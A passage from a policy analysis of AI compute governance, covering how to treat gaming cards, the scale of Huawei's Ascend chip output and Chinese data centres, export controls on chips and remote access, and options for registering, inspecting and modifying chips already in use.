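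### Five ways to treat them

Governments could exempt gaming cards, put governance mechanisms in the top models, limit the links between cards, track bulk purchases, or exempt the cards while lowering the size at which any cluster has to register. These options would burden different people.

| Option | Gamers | Small laboratories | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all gaming cards | None | None | None |
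| Mechanisms in top models | Online checks, and a card that may stop working if a check fails | The same, on hardware they depend on | Location reports from people's homes |
| Limit links between cards | Very little, since games use one card | High, because training on several cards slows down | None |
| Track bulk purchases | None for people buying one or two | Some paperwork | A register of large buyers |
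| Exempt cards, lower the registration floor | None | Registration and possible inspection | Inspectors visit smaller sites |

#### Mechanisms in the top models

Export controls have covered the top models since 2023, so CNAS's case for limited mechanisms on export-controlled consumer cards now applies to the RTX 5090. A location check would help show whether someone had taken one to China. It need not be very intrusive, because a check accurate to 20 miles shows which city a card is in but not whose house. Gamers also accept something similar already. CNAS notes that many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

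A mechanism that limited use would be much harder to justify. Nvidia tried one in 2021, when miners were buying up its gaming cards, by making new cards detect Ethereum mining and halve their mining speed. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed it altogether. Mining was also an easy workload to recognise. A limiter on AI would have to tell one kind of AI arithmetic from another, because games now use a card's AI hardware to sharpen images and generate extra frames, and it would have to do so on a machine that its owner fully controls.

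The line around "top models" would also become outdated as cards improve. An RTX 5080 scores about 3,600 points, so a successor one-third faster would reach 4,800. A fixed line would cover ordinary gaming cards within a few generations, but if regulators raised it each time, the exempt cards would keep getting faster.

#### Limits on links

Restricting communication between gaming cards has the advantage that gamers would hardly notice. Nvidia has already dropped the dedicated connector for linking cards from its top gaming cards. The RTX 3090 Ti of 2022 was the last to have one, and later cards have only the standard slot that joins a card to the rest of the computer, which games also need. A further restriction could slow direct traffic between cards, but data could still travel through the computer's main memory, and the restriction would barely affect running models. Most of the burden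 would fall on university groups and start-ups that train small models on four or eight gaming cards because they can't afford an H100 server.

#### Tracking purchases

Micro Center, an American retailer, now asks anyone buying an RTX 5090 for photo identification, the place where the card will be installed and a signed promise not to export it (Morales, 2026, *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*). The form follows federal guidance on preventing diversion but does not appear to be a federal requirement, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* found that customers are divided about it.

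The form collects a lot of information from honest buyers but gives investigators little they can use. It asks for a home address, which reveals more than a 20-mile location check would. But it does not record the card's serial number, as 快科技 points out, so customs officers who found the card in Shenzhen could not trace it to the buyer.

A better scheme would record serial numbers only for large orders. Scher and colleagues ask governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above 1 H100e, which three RTX 5090s would exceed. That threshold seems too low for gaming cards, since a family or a small design studio might buy three. Recording only orders of ten or more would exempt nearly all such buyers. Someone who wanted the 2,800 cards for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then need more than 300 separate purchases of nine to avoid being recorded, and the distributors who supply the shops would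 have a fair chance of noticing. The scheme would not cover cards people already own, and sellers of used cards would probably ignore it.

#### Counting clusters, whatever is in them

Scher and colleagues count computing capacity rather than rely on product labels, and their definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it. Under their limits of 16 H100e and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, an owner could keep 37 RTX 5090s without declaring them. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 75 sites of that size working together. They also suggest that the H100e limit might have to fall to 8, which would allow 18 cards per site and raise the number of sites needed to more than 150.

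However, capacity limits can cover people they weren't meant for. The treaty counts chips in the same place as one cluster. An internet café with 107 gaming computers, each with a 12-gigabyte card, would exceed the memory limit even though its cards totalled only about 13 H100e and were used only for games. A university computer room could exceed it too. The treaty would need an exemption for separate computers that people sit at and use, and inspectors would then have to check that nobody abused it.

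Scher and colleagues believe that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it worked. That seems right for a card in someone's bedroom, but it doesn't justify ignoring 20,000 cards in a warehouse, where the owner is a company and the privacy at stake is commercial.

The best policy at present is to exempt individual gaming cards, record bulk orders along with the cards' serial numbers, and apply the same registration threshold to gaming and workstation cards as to any other chip. Workstation cards that a maker sells to cloud companies in large numbers should count as AI accelerators, however they are labelled, and carry the same mechanisms. These rules would cover most of the compute that anyone could gather in one place. Gamers would pay almost nothing, and small laboratories would have to register only if they owned several dozen top cards.

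Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent from the cloud instead. If governments did that, gaming cards would be the main hardware a small laboratory could still own, which is another reason to leave modest numbers of them unregulated.

### When the gap would become serious

Leaving gaming cards ungoverned is tolerable as long as dangerous training needs far more of them than anyone can quietly collect. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, a capability that takes 2,800 RTX 5090s today would take about 100 in three years and a single card in a little over seven. Barnett gives a dangerous model that one consumer GPU could train as an example of when governing compute would probably become infeasible. Training methods that tolerate slow links between cards would bring the danger sooner, because slow links are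 gaming cards' main weakness.

Chipmakers could also narrow the difference between gaming cards and data-centre chips. A gaming card with 96 gigabytes of memory would need a third as many units to hold a given model, and a fast connector would remove most of the penalty assumed in the table above. CNAS wanted chip firms to move the two product lines further apart, but Chinese demand now gives Nvidia a reason to sell something in between. A regulator should watch how many gaming and workstation cards go to data centres each quarter. If Nvidia does make 6 million RTX PRO 5500s, they will be a larger gap in hardware governance than all the gaming cards anyone has so far gathered for AI.

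The most immediate danger is a model that does harm when someone simply runs it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on 32 RTX 5090s, fewer than the 37 an owner could keep undeclared under the strictest proposal. Storing it at half a byte per weight reduces accuracy somewhat but lets it fit on 16, which even a floor of 8 H100e would not cover. A single RTX 5090 can already run a model of 50 billion weights at that precision. If a model of that size became dangerous and its weights were public, millions of people would already own the hardware to run it, and a mechanism in next year's cards would not affect the cards they have.

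## Chips made in China and other states outside the regime

Nvidia designs the gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies buy, so the US government can regulate those cards before they ship. It has no such control over an accelerator that Huawei designs, a Chinese foundry makes and a Chinese cloud company installs, and only China's government could require a governance mechanism in that chip.

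### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Memory is the scarcest component, so Epoch AI works out how many chips each of Huawei's memory supplies could support, then multiplies those numbers by the performance of each type of chip. The totals in the last column below come from multiplying Epoch AI's figures in this way.

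| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

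The rows add up to about 870,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's full model gives 880,000. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100e this year, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the edges of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Nvidia's total comes from 5.9 million chips. The gap in the number of chips is much smaller than the gap in computing power because the average Nvidia chip has six to seven times the computing power of the average Ascend.

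The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. The evidence for the smuggling figures is much weaker, and Epoch AI calls them speculative. It infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. About 150,000 of the 910Cs are estimated the same way.

About 40% of this year's Ascend compute depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought some 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

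### Why another estimate is 13%

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million accelerators this year and take about 13% of the world market. DIGITIMES counts chips from all Chinese vendors as a share of the world's, while Epoch AI's 4% compares Huawei's computing power with Nvidia's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

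If 2.12 million chips are 13% of the total, makers worldwide will ship about 16 million. The world is adding roughly 33 million H100e this year, so the average chip provides about 2 H100e, compared with 0.6 for the average Ascend. If other Chinese chips are about as powerful as Huawei's, Chinese chips will add 1.25 million H100e in total, or just under 4% of the world's new compute. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's AI compute, which would put the total slightly lower, at 1.1 million.

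DIGITIMES reports growth of 136%, which implies about 900,000 Chinese chips in 2025. This is hardly more than Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone, probably because DIGITIMES leaves out some weaker chips that Epoch AI counts.

Huawei's main Chinese competitors are Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, and Hygon. DIGITIMES puts Huawei's share of the domestic market at more than half. If Huawei makes 1.5 million of the 2.12 million chips, all the other firms together make about 600,000. Some of these firms can already build large systems. Baidu, for example, announced a cluster of 30,000 of its own chips in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that a smaller designer, Iluvatar CoreX, has published benchmarks in which its newest chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. Companies that pick their own benchmarks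 can usually find some that they win, and these results are little evidence of how many such chips China can make.

Chinese chip designers compete for the same foundry capacity and the same HBM, so an inspector who could count those inputs would know the upper limit of the designers' combined output. The number of designers therefore matters less to a regime than it might seem.

### What limits production

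CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the 2026 increase will reach customers in 2027.

SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also loses a larger share of its chips to defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that under half of SMIC's comparable chips worked, against 90% at TSMC.

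Larger chips are more likely to be defective because they have more area in which a flaw can occur. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres worked, then at the same defect rate only 35% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would work, and 18% of those measuring 665. This is probably why Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. The change gives it more working dies, but each has less computing power.

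Epoch AI's projections vary enormously with the supply of memory:

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output in H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | About 11 million | About 11% |
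| 2030, with optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The rows for Chinese HBM alone are closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because they leave out all smuggling and the chips with slower memory, which make up half of this year's production. Epoch AI considers the row with ten times as much smuggled HBM implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion. Huawei also showed an accelerated roadmap in September, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Better designs would get more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory but would not increase the memory supply.

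The 2030 estimate is the most worrying for anyone planning a fixed cap on training. It is a rough calculation for a chip with no published specifications, but 12 million H100e would be enough for about 40 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much computing power one owner can assemble from these chips at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. They used these to estimate how much heat the building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei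 was selling about four months before it opened.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. It reports that the site draws about 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, and expects another building to bring it to 104,000 H100 equivalents this month.

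At the 40% utilisation assumed for H100s earlier, 81,000 H100e would perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is enough for nearly three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 280 of the 10²⁴ FLOP runs that Scher and colleagues would ban. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a year. At 20% utilisation, which may be more realistic for Huawei's software, it would take two years.

Another Ascend site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it holds 123,000 H100e and will hold 388,000 by late 2027. The expanded site could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity reached 363,000 petaflops in August, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). If officials count 16-bit operations, the two sites make up a little over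 half of that total, which suggests that Epoch AI's estimates are roughly right.

It is less certain whether Chinese developers can use these clusters for large training runs. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre to run its models, not to train them. That order equals half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The site could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

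This year's 950PRs are also poorly suited to training, because they read their memory slowly. Without them, Huawei's 2026 output falls to about 490,000 H100e. That is enough for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, but not quite enough at 20%. But software improves with use, and Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to work on it, so treaty drafters should not assume that Ascends will stay hard to train on.

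### Four ways to deal with Chinese chips

#### Restricting what goes into them

The United States already restricts China's access to HBM, lithography machines and foreign foundries, and the MATCH Act would tighten the rules on equipment. China objects to these controls, but they do not depend on its consent. The November export rule also made it harder for some unapproved chip designers to show a foundry or packager that their product is not a restricted AI chip, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That should help stop front companies like those Huawei allegedly used to buy from TSMC.

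China makes no declarations under these controls, so the evidence has to come from chips and markets. Engineers who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which showed that parts had got past earlier controls. Equipment sales can also give a warning. The Dutch company Besi leads the market in machines that bond one finished die on top of another, a technique Huawei wants to use in its Ascend chips from 2030. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers' share of Besi's sales rose from roughly 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% by the last quarter. US export controls don't cover most of these bonding tools, which is an obvious gap to close, although the Chinese firm Naura unveiled its own version in March.

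Controls on chipmaking inputs reduce the number of chips outside the regime but do not reveal where those chips are. They also become less effective as China replaces foreign suppliers. It would make sense to relax some controls in exchange for governance while China still needs foreign inputs, for example by licensing HBM only for accelerators that carry an agreed mechanism. Such an offer is more valuable now than it will be in 2030 because Huawei is short of memory.

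#### Restricting their use abroad

In May 2025 the US government tried to make Ascend chips legally risky everywhere. General Prohibition 10 of US export law forbids people to use, sell or service goods that they know someone has made or exported in violation of that law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, applied this rule to Chinese AI chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), on the grounds that their makers had probably broken those controls. The law firm Crowell, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, interprets the guidance as banning anyone, American or foreign, from using, selling, financing or servicing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D and comparable Chinese chips.

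BIS's press release went further, saying that using the chips "anywhere in the world" would break US law. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported that the bureau deleted that phrase within days but kept the guidance. The government then described its statement as an alert about risks, according to Fortune (2025). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, lists the guidance as adopted and shows no later change, but this is only weak evidence that BIS would still enforce it.

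In response, China's commerce ministry warned that people who help to enforce the restrictions risk breaking the country's anti-foreign sanctions law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*, this could cover a company that avoided Ascends merely out of concern about US law.

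Such threats have become more credible since 2025. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) reports that in May China issued its first order forbidding compliance with particular US sanctions. The order concerned oil refineries, but the commerce ministry could issue a similar one for chips. A multinational with offices in Shanghai and a data centre in Malaysia might then be unable to obey both governments.

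So far, few Ascend chips have reached other countries. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend units, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. If each unit was a single 910C chip, the system would have equalled about 2,300 H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. That summer, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand.

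Huawei's low exports are probably due more to scarcity than to American threats, because Chinese customers want more Ascends than Huawei can make. Low exports are therefore poor evidence that the guidance works. Customs records and inspections of foreign data centres would be better evidence. If Huawei's output grew to 12 million H100e a year, exporting 5% of it would put 600,000 ungoverned H100e in other countries each year.

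The guidance has no practical force inside China, where nearly all the chips are. Its legal basis also depends on Huawei's suppliers using American technology. If China built the whole supply chain with its own tools, it would be much harder to argue that making each chip broke US law.

#### Agreeing on mechanisms or inspection

The direct solution is for the United States and China to put equivalent mechanisms in their chips. China would have to order Huawei and its competitors to build them in, declare where the chips go and let foreigners check. Adding the mechanisms would take Huawei at least one design cycle, and the declarations and checks would reveal details of Chinese data centres that are now close to state secrets.

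China has called for international cooperation on AI through the United Nations, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for the purpose. As far as the public record shows, it has not offered to put location or usage checks in Ascend chips or to let foreign inspectors count them. It does accept foreign inspectors in other areas, such as at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it could conceivably accept them for chips if other countries accepted the same terms.

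Neither side would easily trust the other's hardware. Chinese officials already suspect hidden features in American chips, and an American inspector would have as much reason to doubt a security module that Huawei had designed and held the keys to. Each side would need to study the other's design, then pick finished chips at random and take them apart. If inspectors examined 300 chips and found none altered, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the chips had been altered.

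One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output is still 8,800 H100e, which could perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if somebody gathered them together. The sample covers only chips that China presents for inspection, so inspectors would also need access to the production records of SMIC and CXMT to detect a hidden production line.

#### Monitoring from outside the chip

If neither side trusts the other's chips, the two sides could put the measuring equipment outside the chips. Power meters on each building would show how much computing was possible, and devices on the network cables could record or limit the traffic between groups of chips. Such equipment works equally well with Ascends, Nvidia chips and legacy hardware of any make.

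The limit on traffic is promising because training a model across several groups of chips sends far more data over the network than inference does. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and the groups exchange two bytes of corrections per weight at each training step. Each exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours over a link capped at 1 gigabit a second, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. The same link could carry some 20,000 written answers a second to users of a trained model.

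A developer could get around much of this by having the groups exchange corrections only once every hundred steps and compressing the corrections fourfold. That would cut the 50 years to less than seven weeks, though the resulting model might be worse. Inspectors would therefore also have to keep each group small, but Huawei's strategy is to build large ones. A CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs by fast links, is equivalent to about 290 H100e, just enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips this quarter, which could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Capping the links between such systems could help to enforce a ban at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, but not the strictest proposal.

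China would have to allow jointly approved devices into its data centres, along with regular visits to check that no cable bypassed them. The United States would have to allow the same at sites like Colossus 2. Neither country would have to run the other's code on its chips. A 1987 missile treaty set a precedent for this kind of bargain. Under it, American inspectors used an X-ray scanner at the gate of a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. China has not publicly responded to any such proposal for AI.

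Evidence of compliance would include intact seals, complete traffic records and power readings that matched the declared number of chips. Satellites can provide some of this evidence without anyone's consent, but their estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for Horinger spans 105,000 H100e, a difference large enough for three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. One visit to inventory the chips would narrow that range more than any number of satellite images.

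Of the four approaches, monitoring from outside requires the least trust in the other side's chips, and it covers both old and new chips. But engineers still have to build and test the monitoring devices, and governments have to want an agreement. Input controls require neither, so they are the realistic policy for now.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Chinese developers also use a lot of compute outside China. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. Their biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, may have reached the equivalent of 250,000 B300s this summer. That is about 570,000 H100e, or around two-thirds of the AI compute Huawei will make this year.

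Renting computing power in this way was mostly legal until November. BIS concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. However, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world since November 2023, as guidance from May 2026 confirmed, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS (2026) added that data centres otherwise following the rules did not have to switch anything off.

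The November rule closes much of the gap between the controls on renting chips and those on buying them. Its limit, equal to about 760 H100s, applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work across connected sites. The rule also covers exported chips that their owner later rents to a Chinese company. A cluster of 250,000 B300s would be about 750 times the limit. China promised "necessary measures" in reply, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

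To judge compliance, officials would need to know who ultimately owns each large customer, how much computing it uses and which sites are linked. Cloud companies hold most of this information for billing, although a customer could use a shell company to hide who owns it.

The rule is a sensible addition to shipment controls if the aim is to slow a rival, but it could make frontier training harder to monitor. A regulator can require a cloud company to report a model that ByteDance trains on governed chips in Malaysia, but may have only satellite images if ByteDance moves the same work to Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia. Commerce could reduce this problem by licensing clusters that have working mechanisms and report large training runs, though that would give Chinese developers more compute than a flat refusal.

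### Other countries that might make their own chips

No other country likely to stay outside a regime is close to China in chipmaking. Russia's chip plants use technology from around the mid-2000s, and India's first large commercial foundry is starting with processes more than a decade old. Either country could design an accelerator, but it would need TSMC or Samsung to make a competitive one, and a rule on foundries could then require the chip to include a governance mechanism.

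South Korea has the means to make AI chips outside the regime, because Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI already sell accelerators. But Korean factories depend on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment, and the country is a close US ally. For now, a government that rejected the regime could get ungoverned chips more easily by buying them from China than by making them.

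### Whether a regime can leave China out

The argument that a regime can work without China starts from how few chips China makes. Chinese designers will add 3% to 4% of the world's new compute this year, so the coverage share could still eventually exceed 95% if everyone else's new chips were governed. A frontier training run at the end of 2026 would need about 1.45 million H100e for 100 days, which is more than Chinese designers will produce all year. Their customers also want most of those chips for running models rather than training them. A regime without China could therefore catch illegal exports, detect most of the world's largest training runs and keep its members well ahead of China.

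The opposing case is that a ban has to stop every forbidden run, and China already has clusters large enough for runs that most of the proposed treaties would forbid. It also has places to put more chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, a tenth of China's capacity could hold more than a million H100e. China also has imported Nvidia chips, which are more numerous than its domestic chips and easier to train on.

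Which view is right depends on whether the rest of the world keeps building larger models. China's output, like the legacy stock, looks small only in comparison with a growing frontier. If the members of a regime stopped at 10²⁷ FLOP, the campus at Ulanqab could reach the same scale within about a year. American developers would be unlikely to accept a cap on those terms, and their government would have little reason to impose one.

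Governments can therefore start a monitoring or export-control regime without China, but a lasting cap on training would need China's participation. For perhaps two to four years, the shortage of HBM will keep Chinese production small enough for outsiders to estimate and foreign memory valuable enough for China to bargain for it.

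## Registering, buying back and retiring chips already in use

Rules on new production do not affect the chips people already own, which total about 50 million H100e. No government appears to have a full list of them, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no central tracking of AI chips anywhere. A regime needs such a list before it can do much about existing chips, because inspectors cannot watch, modify or buy a chip they don't know about.

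### Building a register

A register needs a rule about what owners must declare. Scher and colleagues apply their threshold of 16 H100e to chips in one place, and to chips in different places if the links between the machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Without the rule on links, an owner could split 30 H100s evenly between two neighbouring buildings and declare none of them.

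Owners would list each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. A good register would also name the site's operator and main customer, since the owner often does not control the chips.

An article in the magazine Asterisk points out that makers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, so officials could start with the makers' sales records. The first buyer is often a server manufacturer such as Dell or Supermicro, so officials would need those companies' records too. Asking the largest owners directly is quicker. Declarations from the five biggest could cover some 35 million H100e, though registering the other 14.5 million would take most of the work.

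Officials would then compare the makers' lists with the owners'. A number that only the maker lists belongs to an undeclared chip, and a number that only an owner lists is a mistake or a forgery. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose that inspectors check entries against factory logs, shipping documents and cloud companies' records.

A printed serial number is easy to copy, and Scher and Thiergart do not expect serial numbers alone to stop a determined cheat. The H100 allows a better test because it contains a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can send the chip a random number, have the chip sign it with the key, and check the signature against the maker's records. A dummy with a copied label could not produce the signature. It is unclear how well the H100 protects its key from someone who takes the chip apart.

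The register also has to keep up with sales and breakdowns. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval for every transfer, and an updated register at least every 90 days. Large operators would find the notice period hard to follow if it applied to repairs. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year, so an operator with a million chips would replace about 140 a day. A workable rule would let operators swap chips within a declared site and report the changes in batches, but keep the notice period for chips that leave the site.

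#### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can check a register without seeing every chip. CNAS gives a formula for the number of random inspections they need:

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N ÷ S)

Here S is the number of registered chips, N is the number missing, and p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, 229 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

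The number of inspections needed to notice missing chips depends on the fraction missing, and so on the training threshold. There are 14.5 million H100e outside the five big owners, counted here as one chip each. If 290,000 were missing, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 114 inspections would give a 90% chance of noticing. If 290 were missing, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, the same chance would require about 115,000 inspections.

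Even the larger number of inspections is affordable. CNAS estimates that an inspection would cost about $200, assuming owners post chips to a regional office at short notice and get them back within days. At that price, 115,000 inspections would cost $23 million, plus the cost of extra staff. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by the US government. For every million chips, about 70 inspections a month, concentrated on larger sites, would give a 95% chance of detecting a diverted chip within six months. Grunewald estimates the cost at $2.5 million a year.

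Sampling cannot find a chip that nobody declared. Smugglers can also pass an audit by showing replica servers that do not work, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes. Inspectors should therefore switch the servers on and test the chips' signatures.

### Moving chips to declared sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than a register. Article V would give each country 120 days to find and list every cluster above 16 H100e and bring it into a site open to international inspectors. Owners could not break up clusters to get below that threshold. Nobody could destroy a chip without oversight, and a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

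Large data centres could be declared and stay where they are, and their owners would keep the chips. Clusters of under 1,000 H100e would mostly have to move to larger centres, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The authors think this is the only feasible method at present, short of destroying the chips, because current chips are not secure enough to govern from a distance. They reject voluntary declaration because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

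The authors admit that small clusters will be hard to find. The table combines their assessment with a staged timetable from an appendix to the treaty.

| Cluster size in H100e | Registered by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

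The timetable does not match Article V, which sets a 120-day deadline for every cluster above the floor. By the paper's own figures, 100 H100e can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, so a cluster just under that size could finish about six forbidden runs before the two-year deadline. Starting with the largest clusters is still sensible, since they hold most of the compute, but a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have a serious gap for its first two years.

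The authors also concede that countries may need to build more data-centre space. If a tenth of the 14.5 million H100e outside the big five is in clusters of under 1,000, those chips would need about 2 gigawatts at their new sites, assuming 1,400 watts per H100e including cooling. That is twelve times what Huawei's Horinger site draws. No country could build that much capacity in 120 days, so countries would have to monitor many medium-sized clusters where they are, which takes more inspectors.

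### Lighter registries

A government that does not need to enforce a ban could choose a simpler form of registration. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a ledger of new chips bound for AI supercomputers, to which makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar registry, in which the United States and its allies would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. CNAS would begin with exported chips only. The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked the US government to list only large concentrations of advanced chips in the country. Scher and Thiergart also consider registering buildings of at least 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s.

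| What the registry lists | Who reports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Makers, sellers and resellers | Chips already sold |
| Exported chips | Exporters and foreign owners | Chips in the United States |
| Large US clusters | Probably their owners | Small clusters and other countries |
| Data centres above 1 megawatt | Operators | Smaller sites |
| All clusters above 16 H100e | Owners, through their governments | Clusters below the floor |

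A registry of new chips is the easiest kind to run because few companies have to report, but it would leave out every chip sold before it began. Governments could fill part of that gap cheaply by asking chipmakers to add their past sales, which would at least identify the first buyers.

Whether a data-centre registry is enough depends on the ban's compute threshold. A site with 1,000 H100s would need decades to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 29 days to perform 10²⁴, so a registry that would suit a ban at 10²⁷ would be nearly useless at 10²⁴. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because distributed training could let several buildings work as one, and because only a small fraction of the world's data centres are likely to contain AI chips.

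### What to do with a declared chip

The cheapest option is to leave the chips in a monitored site. Inspectors would rely on cameras, door checks and power meters, and the owners could keep using the chips. This is probably the only realistic option for the five biggest owners. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, rival governments that did not trust the monitoring could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The owners would then earn nothing from the chips.

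A regime could also add a mechanism to old chips. New firmware is the quickest way, but an owner can decline the update. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with security patches, which would work better on individuals than on governments. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate processor that technicians could plug into a spare slot or fit in place of the network card. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a similar device for checking location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would need to reach each chip to install these devices, so the regime would need a good register first.

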